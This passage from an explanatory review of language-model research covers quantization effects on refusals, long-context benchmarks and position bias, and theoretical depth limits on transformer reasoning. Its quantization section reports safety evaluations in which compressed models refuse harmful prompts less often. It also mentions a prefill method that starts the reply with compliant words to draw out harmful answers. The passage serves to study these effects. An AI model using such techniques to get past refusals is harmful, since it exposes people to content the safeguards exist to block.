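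Each compression method produces its own errors, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, which helps explain why studies disagree even about the same model. In Kaya's tests, Q4_K_M had no significant effect on Qwen or Llama 3.2 3B, which fits the small changes Kadadekar found for that format. AWQ shifted Qwen but not Llama in Kaya's tests, whereas Kadadekar found that it lowered Llama's refusals by 22.7 points. The two studies used different AWQ implementations, prompts and scoring methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

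Kaya also made 8-bit versions as a control. They worded most replies differently from the originals, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in verdict nearly cancelled out. So a few examples of a compressed model complying where the original refused are weak evidence that compression made the model less safe.

### What a changed refusal rate means

A model sometimes refuses less often only because it has stopped producing valid answers. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of harmful prompts and unsafe answers to 6.9%. With SmoothQuant, both figures fell to zero because 99.8% of its answers were invalid. Looking at only one of these figures could lead a reader to conclude that the model had lost all its caution or had become perfectly safe, depending on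 the figure.

In other cases, the model was already close to answering differently. Errors in the weights mostly reverse choices that were nearly tied, as rounding errors do during a run. Hua and colleagues found that the least certain answers switched 10% to 20% of the time after compression, while the most certain switched less than 2% of the time on most datasets. When they trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its answers switched. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small model that makes decisions in a single pass. Its decisions changed in 0.5% of cases at eight bits, 5.4% at four and 15.3% at three, mostly where the original margin was small.

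Ferrara uses this idea to explain why some behaviour stays stable for so long. If the margin in favour of refusing is *m* and the errors change it by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*, the chance of a switch is

Φ(−*m*/*σ*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Removing one bit roughly doubles *σ*. If *m* is four times *σ* at four bits, the chance of a switch is about 0.003%. It rises to 2.3% at three bits and 16% at two. So a refusal rate can look unaffected by compression and then drop suddenly. The formula assumes that errors push in both directions equally often, however, and Kaya's results show that a particular copy can lean one way.

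A study would need to find a consistent shift across different kinds of requests to show that compression had changed a model's values. Kaya found much narrower shifts. The compressed Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, but it refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. The extra refusals therefore came from the style of the requests rather than from better recognition of harm. Qwen's shift appeared when Kaya started the reply with words that strongly suggested compliance, but not when the model answered harmful requests on its own.

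Kadadekar's measurements are also evidence against a deep change. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and affects whether the model refuses. In every compressed version Kadadekar checked, including those that refused far less often, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, where 1 means identical. The versions that refused less often still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction leads to refusal less reliably.

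A large drop in refusals is a problem for people who use the copy, whatever the explanation. Kaya recommends using an 8-bit copy when there is enough memory, and comparing any 4-bit copy with its original on the same prompts.

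## Long inputs and the context window

The context window limits how much text a model can take into account at once. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published test results, dates the first one-million-token window to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. By March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered windows of that size too. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words.

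Text that doesn't fit in the context window can't affect the answer. Text in the middle of a long input often affects the answer less than text at the start or the end, though this varies a lot between models. A model with a larger window often doesn't make better use of long texts, though many people assume it does.

### Beyond the window

If a set of documents is 1.2 million tokens long and the software passes only the last million to the model, the first 200,000 can't change the probability of any word. However, this limit applies to a single forward pass, and a long task takes many. Software can work around it with compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier text and continues from the summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a score of 84.3% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. The software compacted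 the text at 200,000 tokens, and the model could use up to ten million tokens in total, ten times its window. The model loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless it looks it up again.

Files can also preserve information beyond the context window. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes five rounds, each with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens and the code from the round before. The rebuilt programs passed 83% of the hidden tests after one round and 93% after five.

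The provider chooses the advertised window, so it may also be smaller than the input a model can handle. Anthropic's public service accepts up to a million tokens, but Anthropic used an internal setting to run some longer tests on Claude Opus 4.6. If a request just above a million tokens fails, the cause may therefore be the service's limit rather than the model's.

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave language models a question together with many documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Chowdhury (2026) recounts in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. The models did well when the document was near the start or end of the input and worse when it was in between. The drop was severe for GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time. The effect became known by the 2023 paper's title.

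Those models are now several generations old, but the experiment's design is still good because it changes only the order of the documents. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design. An automated research system wrote most of the paper and ran the experiments, which tested two models based on Llama 2 with inputs of about 28,000 tokens, each containing one useful document among many irrelevant ones.

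The system measured how much attention each document received as the model produced the first token of its answer. It then moved the documents with the most attention to the end and asked the question again. For one model, this raised accuracy from 72.8% to 94.8%, and the useful document almost always ended up last or next to last. So the useful document had usually received enough attention for the system to identify it, but the model often failed to answer correctly from it in its original position.

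The second model strongly favoured text near the end. Sorting the documents once raised its accuracy from 35.8% to 47.2%, and sorting them five times raised it to 70.7%. The system also adjusted the attention scores for position before sorting. It used the documents that received little attention to estimate how much attention a document gets from its position alone. With this correction, one sort gave 55.8%, which closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. The correction changed nothing for the first model. Position bias clearly hurts the second model, but this correction recovers only part of the loss, and it was tuned on the test questions.

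### How the architecture could produce a U-shape

Two theories from 2026 trace the U-shape to two parts that nearly all language models share.

One is the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose an input has three tokens and attention always spreads evenly over the positions it can reach. After one layer, the last position contains a third of each token. The middle position contains half of the first token and half of the second, and the first position contains only the first token. In the next layer, the last position averages all three. The first token's share is now

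(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18, or 61%

The first token's share has grown because it reaches the last position both directly and through the positions in between. The last token can pass only through its own position, so its share falls to 1/9, or 11%.

The other part is the residual connection, which lets each position keep some of what it already held:

new content = (1 − *λ*) × old content + *λ* × average over this and earlier positions

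Here *λ* is the weight of attention, and 1 − *λ* is the weight of the residual connection. The model predicts the next token at the last position, which mostly keeps the last token. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last position in the three-token example.

| Layers | Weight of the residual connection | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
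| 2 | 0 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 30% | 19% | 50% |

With two layers and equal weights, the middle token contributes least, so the curve of contribution by position is U-shaped, but with ten layers and the same weights, almost all of the contribution comes from the first token. The U-shape returns if each layer keeps more of its input.

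Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of these effects in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Wu and colleagues had proved in 2025 that with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, which doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that with residual connections, the outcome depends on the sum of the attention weights *λ* over all layers. The first token's share still approaches 100% if this sum grows without limit as layers are added, but later tokens keep a share if the sum stays finite.

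Some models represent position with a method called ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token. This shifts influence towards recent tokens.

### Predicted and measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with real models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured each input token's influence by calculating how strongly a tiny change in its embedding affects the probability of the model's most likely next token. They averaged the results, typically over 1,000 passages of 256 tokens. To predict influence, they measured the balance between attention and the residual connection in each layer, without using the influence measurements.

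The distance between the two profiles is how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.09 for the new theory, or about 23 tokens in a text of 256. It was 0.62 for the theory with attention alone and 0.60 for a version that gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer. The new theory was closer in all 30 cases.

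The 85% improvement is impressive partly because the older theories fit real models so badly. They put nearly all the influence on the first token, so a distance of 0.62 means that the average influence in real models lies about 62% of the way through the text. A theory that gave every position equal influence would put the average at 50%, so its distance could be as low as about 0.12. The new theory fits much better than the older ones, but it may not be much closer than assuming no position bias at all.

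A better test is to change one part of a model and see whether the profile changes as predicted. Herasimchyk and colleagues made attention stronger or weaker relative to the residual connection in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change for early and late tokens in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection affects how much influence each position has.

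The influence profiles from Herasimchyk and colleagues are weaker evidence about why a model fails to find a fact in a long document. Most of the tests used 256 tokens and some used 2,048, both tiny fractions of a modern context window. Influence on the next word also differs from accuracy. In ordinary text, the next word depends mostly on the last few words, so a good model should give them the most influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and retrieval failures to future work.

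### A U-shape before training

Their prediction uses measurements from trained models, so training could have created the balance that produces the U-shape. Chowdhury avoids this problem by studying models with random weights. In such a model, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention spreads almost evenly, as in the three-token example. For a long text, Chowdhury derives an exact formula. With *H* layers and no residual connections, the influence of a token at position *x*, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end, is

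(ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, the relative influence of every position is 1, so no position has an advantage. With two layers, it is 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through the text, 0.69 halfway through and 0.01 at 99%. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury then measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with inputs of 2,048 tokens. The measured ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. Removing RoPE, the model's positional encoding, which many researchers had blamed for the U-shape, made almost no difference.

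So the U-shape doesn't need training data, and anyone who knew the architecture could have predicted it before training began. But an untrained model can't answer questions, so this only shows the bias at the start of training. We also need to know how much of that bias training removes.

In the one small model that Chowdhury compared before and after full training, training removed none of the positional bias. The most influential position had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. The trained model had also learned to respond to content. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model's influence profile had sharp peaks where each new excerpt began, and the untrained model's didn't.

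Chowdhury calls the middle a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks factorially with depth, and concludes that retrieval from it is very hard for standard models. This seems too strong, because the factorial comes from the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, information can skip most layers and use attention in just one, and these paths reach every position equally. The measured ratio in the untrained model is also only about 100, far below 23!, which is about 2.6 × 10^22.

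Huan and Yuan (2026) are more cautious in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. In their analysis, the causal mask can favour early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage for late ones, but neither alone guarantees a U-shape. The shape also depends on the learned weights, the data and how the model turns its final state into a prediction.

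### Why length matters too

A fact can be hard to find in a long text regardless of its position. Attention weights add up to 1, so in a longer text the same total is divided among more tokens. Suppose the token with the answer has an attention score 10 higher than every other token's. It receives 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but 2% among a million. To get back to 96%, its score would have to be about 17 higher than the others.

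This argument is a simplification, because a model has many layers that can each search in a different way, and training can teach the model to produce larger differences in score. It still gives a reason to expect performance to fall gradually as inputs get longer, well before they fill the window, but it doesn't establish a hard limit.

Chroma's 2025 report *Context Rot* found such a decline in 18 models, even on simple tasks. Chroma benefits from this conclusion because it sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that developers can put less text in the prompt. But other results are similar, including those from companies that sell models with long context windows.

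### The same window with very different results

A test called MRCR v2 measures this decline. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same topic. It then has to reproduce one specific reply, such as the fourth. The hardest version has eight such replies. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct reply.

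All the models in the table accept about a million tokens. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini models come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, and those for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 come from *Long Context Benchmarks*. The scores for Opus 4.7 come from a blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | About 500,000 to 1 million tokens |
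|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% |

Small differences in this table don't mean much, because different organisations ran the tests with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.2, for example, has scores of 63.9%, 70.0% and 77.0% for the shorter inputs, depending on who tested it and how they averaged the results. But these differences in testing can't explain a range from 18.5% to 78.3% on the longer inputs, especially since Anthropic tested the models at both ends of that range.

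The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. GPT-5.2 usually had a window of 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of the size of Gemini 3 Pro's. But in tests by the website Context Arena on inputs that fit in the smaller window, GPT-5.2 scored 63.9% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.4%.

Extending the window doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's models better or worse at shorter lengths. GPT-5.4 has about four times the window of GPT-5.2, and their scores differed by at most 2.3 points at any length both could handle. GPT-5.4 scored at least 86% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, then 79.3%, 57.5% and 36.6% each time the length doubled. This decline would be easy to miss from GPT-5.2's results alone, because that model's window ended where the steepest part began.

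These results also limit what the theories of the U-shape can explain. The companies don't publish these models' full designs, but the models almost certainly all use causal masks and residual connections. A feature they all share can't explain why one model scores four times as high as another. MRCR scores also combine answers from different positions, so they don't show whether the failures cluster in the middle.

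### The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token window, and it did far better on MRCR than Sonnet 4.5 had a few months earlier. Its successor, Opus 4.7, had the same window but scored 33 points lower than Opus 4.6 on the shorter inputs and 46 points lower on the longer ones.

The new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 splits the same text into more tokens, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between its scores and Opus 4.6's. When the inputs became roughly four times as long, Opus 4.6 lost only about 14 points and still scored higher than Opus 4.7 did on the shorter inputs. The scores for Opus 4.6 come from runs with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, so a difference in how much the two models reasoned may explain part of the gap. Differences in training probably explain much of the rest.

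Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on another test, GraphWalks, which fills the input with a network of linked nodes that have random-looking names. The model has to find particular nodes by following the links. The table shows the F1 scores from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, written as percentages. Tuck and Verma used the same measure for the Spelling Bee. BFS stands for breadth-first search, the harder of the two tasks.

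| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | BFS, 256,000 tokens | BFS, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 48.6% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6% | 56.6% | 76.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3% | 83.3% | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 45.4% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the score on the longest inputs of MRCR, which tests telling eight similar replies apart, fell by more than half. The score on BFS, which tests following links through a network, more than doubled. These are different skills, and training can improve one while the other declines, so the results don't show that Opus 4.7 became better or worse overall at using long texts.

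A test's name can also overstate the length of its inputs. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% on a version of BFS called "1M", but half of the problems were only 256,000 tokens long, and the model did much better on those. It scored 16.3% on the million-token problems alone.

### One fact or several

In the simplest tests of long inputs, the model must find one sentence that is unlike anything around it, such as one giving a password in the middle of a novel. The question usually shares words with that sentence, so attention can find it by its content. A model can do this almost perfectly and still be unreliable on a task that needs several facts.

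MRCR is harder because all eight replies match the request about equally well, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

The two GraphWalks tasks show what happens when a model has to combine facts. In the parents task, the model has to find every node with a link to a given node. These may be scattered throughout the text, but the model knows from the start which name to look for. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it has to find every node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node. It can't look for the nodes two steps away until it has found those one step away, and if it misses one, it may also miss the nodes reached through it. If it finds 90% of the links at each step, and only one path leads to each node, it will find 81% of the nodes two steps away and 73% of those three steps away.

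The extra steps make a large difference even when the length stays the same. Opus 4.6 scored 95.4% on parents and 61.1% on BFS with 256,000 tokens, and 48.6% and 16.3% with a million. Asking whether a contract mentions a penalty is like the simple search, while asking which obligations remain after three later amendments is more like BFS. A high score on the simple search is weak evidence that a model will answer the question about amendments correctly.

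These scores have improved quickly. The website Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, scored 79.4% on BFS and 97.5% on parents with a million tokens. Months earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored 16.3% and 48.6% with the same nominal window. Developers have released newer models since, so the best ones may now score higher.

Comparisons over time are getting harder because the tests keep changing. The long-context section of the system card for Opus 4.8 covers only GraphWalks, and the one for Opus 5 covers only ProgramBench. There is a reasonable case for dropping MRCR, since few people fill a prompt with near-copies of the same reply. ProgramBench is closer to real work, but it is a weaker measure of how well a model uses long texts, because a model can also do badly on it by being bad at programming. Without MRCR scores, readers can't tell from these cards whether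 later models recovered what Opus 4.7 lost.

### The same text in different languages

How much text fits in a window depends on the language as well as the tokenizer. CLEAR (October 2026) counts one sentence as 13 tokens in English and 78 in Amharic. If that sentence were typical, a million-token window would hold only as much Amharic as a window of about 167,000 tokens holds of English, and a user who pays by the token would pay six times as much for the same content. One sentence isn't enough to establish the average ratio, and another tokenizer could give a very different one.

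Differences between tokenizers also complicate the MRCR test. OpenAI grouped the problems by length, with the longest group meant to reach about a million tokens. When Anthropic ran them on Opus 4.6, some exceeded the million-token limit of its public service because Claude's tokenizer split the same text into more tokens.

For a language like Amharic, the main problem may be that the model performs worse on long inputs, even when they fit in the window. An English document of 100,000 tokens is well within the range where GPT-5.4 did well on MRCR. At six tokens for every one in English, the Amharic translation would take 600,000 tokens, which still fits in the window, but GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% at that length. The MRCR problems are in English, so only a test in Amharic could show how well the model would handle the translation. It might do better than that score suggests, because 600,000 tokens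 of Amharic contain far fewer words and facts than the same number in English, or worse, because models are usually trained on much less Amharic.

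## Fixed depth and step-by-step reasoning

Following links through a graph is one of the hardest of the long-input tasks. It is also the standard example in mathematical work on what a neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute.

A language model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. There are theorems about how this restricts what the model can compute, but they concern a single forward pass and inputs that grow without limit, and many also rely on an unproven conjecture. People often go further and infer that a language model can't solve problems that need many steps in sequence, and some conclude that it can't reason at all.

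### Following a chain of links

Suppose a prompt lists links in random order, such as 17 → 4, 9 → 30 and 4 → 9, and the task is to find the number 100 links after 17. A person would go from 17 to 4, from 4 to 9, and so on. If each layer of a network could follow only one link, a 61-layer network could follow at most 61 of the 100.

A network can do better by working on all the numbers at once. The list links 17 to 4 and 4 to 9. One round of attention can combine these links, so that the position for 17 holds 9, which is two links away. If every position does the same, the distance covered doubles with each further round. Seven rounds cover 128 links, and 20 rounds cover about a million.

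The number of layers this method needs grows slowly, as the logarithm of the chain's length, but for any fixed number of layers, some chains are too long. Theorists compare transformers with circuits to show that no other method would work either.

### What one pass can compute

A circuit consists of simple gates that connect its inputs to a single output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it.

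TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. AC0 is defined the same way, but without majority gates. For example, a lamp that starts off ends up on if people press its switch an odd number of times. Determining whether the lamp ends up on is a problem in TC0, because majority gates can be used to count, but it is not in AC0.

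A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because it processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Attention takes averages over many positions, and majority gates can compute these averages. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. In the table, *n* is the input length.

| Precision of each number | Written steps before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
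|---|---|---|
| Constant | None, or about log *n* | At most AC0 |
| Grows like log *n* | None, or about log *n* | At most TC0 |
| Grows like log *n* | Proportional to *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve in about *n*² steps |
| Grows like log *n* | Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of *n*. It includes sorting, finding routes and most other everyday computing. Theorists often let precision grow like log *n* because telling *n* positions apart takes about log *n* bits, or about 20 bits for a million positions. The results in the last two rows also assume an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest.

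The bound doesn't quite prove that one pass can't follow a long chain. Following a chain takes very little memory, because you only have to remember where you are. The class of problems that need so little memory is called L, and most theorists believe it contains problems outside TC0. If it does, following a chain is one of those problems. But Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC0 equals P, a class believed to be much larger, as open in August 2026.

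Constant precision may seem the more realistic assumption, because real models keep the same number format however long the input is. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study this case for transformers with ordinary softmax attention that looks only at earlier positions. In their main result, the transformer has no information about position, and it can recognise exactly the patterns that a simple machine could recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. It can therefore tell whether anyone has pressed the lamp's switch, because once the answer is yes it stays yes, but it can't tell whether the lamp is on, because the lamp keeps returning to earlier states.

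When attention spreads over too many positions, each weight becomes so small that it rounds to zero, and the information disappears.

### What writing adds

If the model can write out the chain, each forward pass has to follow only one link. For example, the model writes 4, then finds the link from 4 and writes 9, and the text records its place in the chain.

The proof that written steps are enough for everything in P extends this idea to any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up all the movements so far to get the machine's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there,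 a task well suited to attention.

In theory, a few written steps don't help a transformer much. With about log *n* of them, it stays within TC0, and for an input of a million tokens that is only about 20 steps, or some multiple of 20. Many short chains of thought can't replace a long one either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with a majority vote over many short ones, on the problem of finding which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. One chain whose length is polynomial in the graph's size can solve the problem. If L contains problems outside TC0, a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance on large graphs, because a majority gate can count the votes and so the whole vote stays within TC0.

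Mirtaheri and colleagues also give a more exact result for a simplified model of reasoning, in which each written step reveals only the neighbours of one point. Suppose there are two separate paths of 100 links with shuffled labels, and the task is to say which of two end points lies on the same path as the start. Then 99 steps are always enough, while with 49 or fewer the answer is right exactly half the time. This assumes that the network doesn't use the doubling method to look many links ahead in one pass, so the result describes how models tend to work, not what the architecture allows. They also tested small models they had trained for a related task, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. In both cases, there was a range of lengths where making the chain of thought slightly shorter meant that far more attempts were needed to compensate.

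The theorem about P assumes precision that grows with the input, which real models don't have. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, largely address this limitation. They show that a transformer with ordinary attention and very coarse rounding can run any Turing machine if its depth and width grow like the logarithm of the number of steps. They calculate that bf16 rounding is good enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

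### Growing inputs and ordinary ones

A statement about all input lengths can be true without implying anything about the lengths people use. Even if no fixed number of layers can follow every chain, 32 layers could be enough for every chain that anyone will ever put in a prompt. In principle, a large enough network could store the answer to every possible input up to a given length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how large a graph a model of a given depth can handle when it uses the doubling method to check whether two points are connected. The method takes 18 layers, plus two for each doubling. A model with 32 layers can therefore do seven doublings, enough for any graph of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit is about 2.1 billion points.

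These figures don't account for the number of tokens the method needs. In a network with branches, it checks every possible midpoint between every pair of points, using a blank padding token for each combination. For 128 points, that is 128³, or about 2.1 million tokens, twice the size of a one-million-token window. For 2.1 billion points, just listing which pairs are linked would take more than 10¹⁸ tokens. The method also uses some attention that can look ahead in the text, which ordinary language models don't have. The result shows that 32 layers are deep enough for networks of this size, but it doesn't show that an existing 32-layer model could handle them.

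Another theorem, which Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, needs no unproved conjecture but applies only to absurdly long inputs. It concerns a task in which the number of functions to apply in sequence equals the number of layers, *L*. A transformer with *H* attention heads of size *d* and *p* bits of precision can't do this task if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, applied the theorem to real models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the left side is 57,344. The theorem would apply only to a prompt whose length in tokens is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will succeed on any real prompt.

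### What training finds

All these results concern whether suitable weights exist. Training might not find them, as with the small Qwen2.5 models that could add 30-digit numbers only after an AI agent had edited their weights. So a proof that a transformer can do something doesn't guarantee that any trained model can. Impossibility proofs do apply to every model that meets their assumptions.

In some experiments, trained models closely match theoretical predictions. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, and measured how many rearrangements each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. When they varied only the depth, the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rearrangements, as they had predicted. According to the fitted line, going from 6 to 24 layers raises the limit from about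 23 rearrangements to about 310. When they kept six layers and made the network eight times as wide, the limit rose only from about 9 to about 30.

This is good evidence that depth matters for such tasks, because the prediction was specific and the experiment changed only one property at a time. But Merrill and Sabharwal used the best of several training runs for each size, so the line shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

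Li and Cotterell also found that training results matched their theory. Their transformers learned every pattern in the predicted class and applied it perfectly to inputs longer than those in training. For patterns outside the class, the transformers always made mistakes on longer inputs, whatever the learning rate or starting weights.

Brösamle and Eckstein, however, warn that transformers are hard to train on some tasks they can express. They trained small models to solve Sudokus with a standard search that tries a digit, continues, and backtracks when stuck. Models that periodically replaced their earlier steps with a summary, much like the compaction agents use, reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept every step failed once the record grew past a certain length.

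Earlier theory suggested that such a model needed higher precision, while Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggested that it needed to be larger. In tests on Sudoku, making the model larger clearly helped with longer records, while going from 16 to 32 bits of precision made almost no difference. Sudoku is only one task, but the result suggests that a theorem whose assumptions don't fit real models can be a poor guide to improving them.

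### When writing out the steps helps

Kurtulush tested three ordinary chat models (Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) on five standard question sets. The models either had to answer directly, usually in at most 32 tokens, or could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens. A direct answer can still take several forward passes, but it leaves no room to write down intermediate results.

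On two sets of maths problems, writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. The table shows the larger Qwen model's results on the maths problems, grouped by estimated number of steps.

| Estimated steps | MATH, direct | MATH, written steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written steps |
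|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct answers got much worse as the number of steps increased, while answers with written steps hardly changed. The gap was about as large on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it. The last GSM8K row has only 14 problems, though, and the number of steps in MATH is a rough estimate from counting equations.

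The pattern fits the idea that direct answers are limited by how many dependent steps a model can do internally. But problems with more steps are also harder in other ways, and written steps give a model both more computation and a place to store results. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two benefits.

It also isn't a test of the theorems, although Kurtulush labels the question sets with complexity classes such as TC0 and P-complete (the hardest problems in P). A complexity class describes how much harder a problem gets as its inputs grow, so it doesn't really apply to a fixed set of school maths problems. Kurtulush also had another language model sort the questions by type of computation, and its labels often differed from the original ones.

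Kurtulush had also expected written steps to reduce accuracy on the knowledge questions, but they didn't. The only clear harm was in programming, where the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7% when it explained its reasoning first. The larger model's score rose from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the fall. The smaller model did better than the larger one when both wrote code directly, which suggests that formatting or the 256-token limit affected the scores. The study's breakdown of the programming results by number of steps also can't be right, because it implies that the larger model solved about 16% of the problems directly, when its overall score was 62.2%.

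### Multiplication with and without written steps

Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit multiplications, followed by a long addition. In the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, models that had to answer at once mostly failed at multiplication, though many did well at addition. The table shows the share of products each model got exactly right and the average number of tokens it wrote with its maximum amount of reasoning.

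| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

In Kreitner and colleagues' tests of the harder operations, average tokens per calculation ranged from 1,820 for GPT OSS 120B on multiplication to 28,086 for GPT-5 on powers and roots, although the paper gives the range as 5,000 to 30,000. Writing more isn't enough to make a model accurate. GPT OSS got 87.2% of the multiplications right with the fewest tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't verify that the closed ones complied.

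Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply, so multiplication is in TC0. The depth-limit theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the failures in the table.

Kreitner and colleagues also trained a model with only six layers and 117 million parameters that multiplied and divided almost perfectly without writing out steps. It received each number as a single token that encoded the number's 64 binary digits, and it produced all the digits of the answer at once. The large models almost certainly have far more layers, so a lack of depth doesn't explain why they fail at multiplication. The small model had a better representation of numbers and 30 million training examples for each operation. It still had trouble with powers and standard deviations, which require several operations in a row.

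The mistakes also depend on more than depth. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and looked at the wrong digits in each column. For example, 47 × 36 is 1,692, so a model that answers 1,672 has the tens digit wrong but still odd. Random mistakes would preserve whether a digit is odd or even about 44% of the time.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that stayed odd or even | Products exactly right |
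|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

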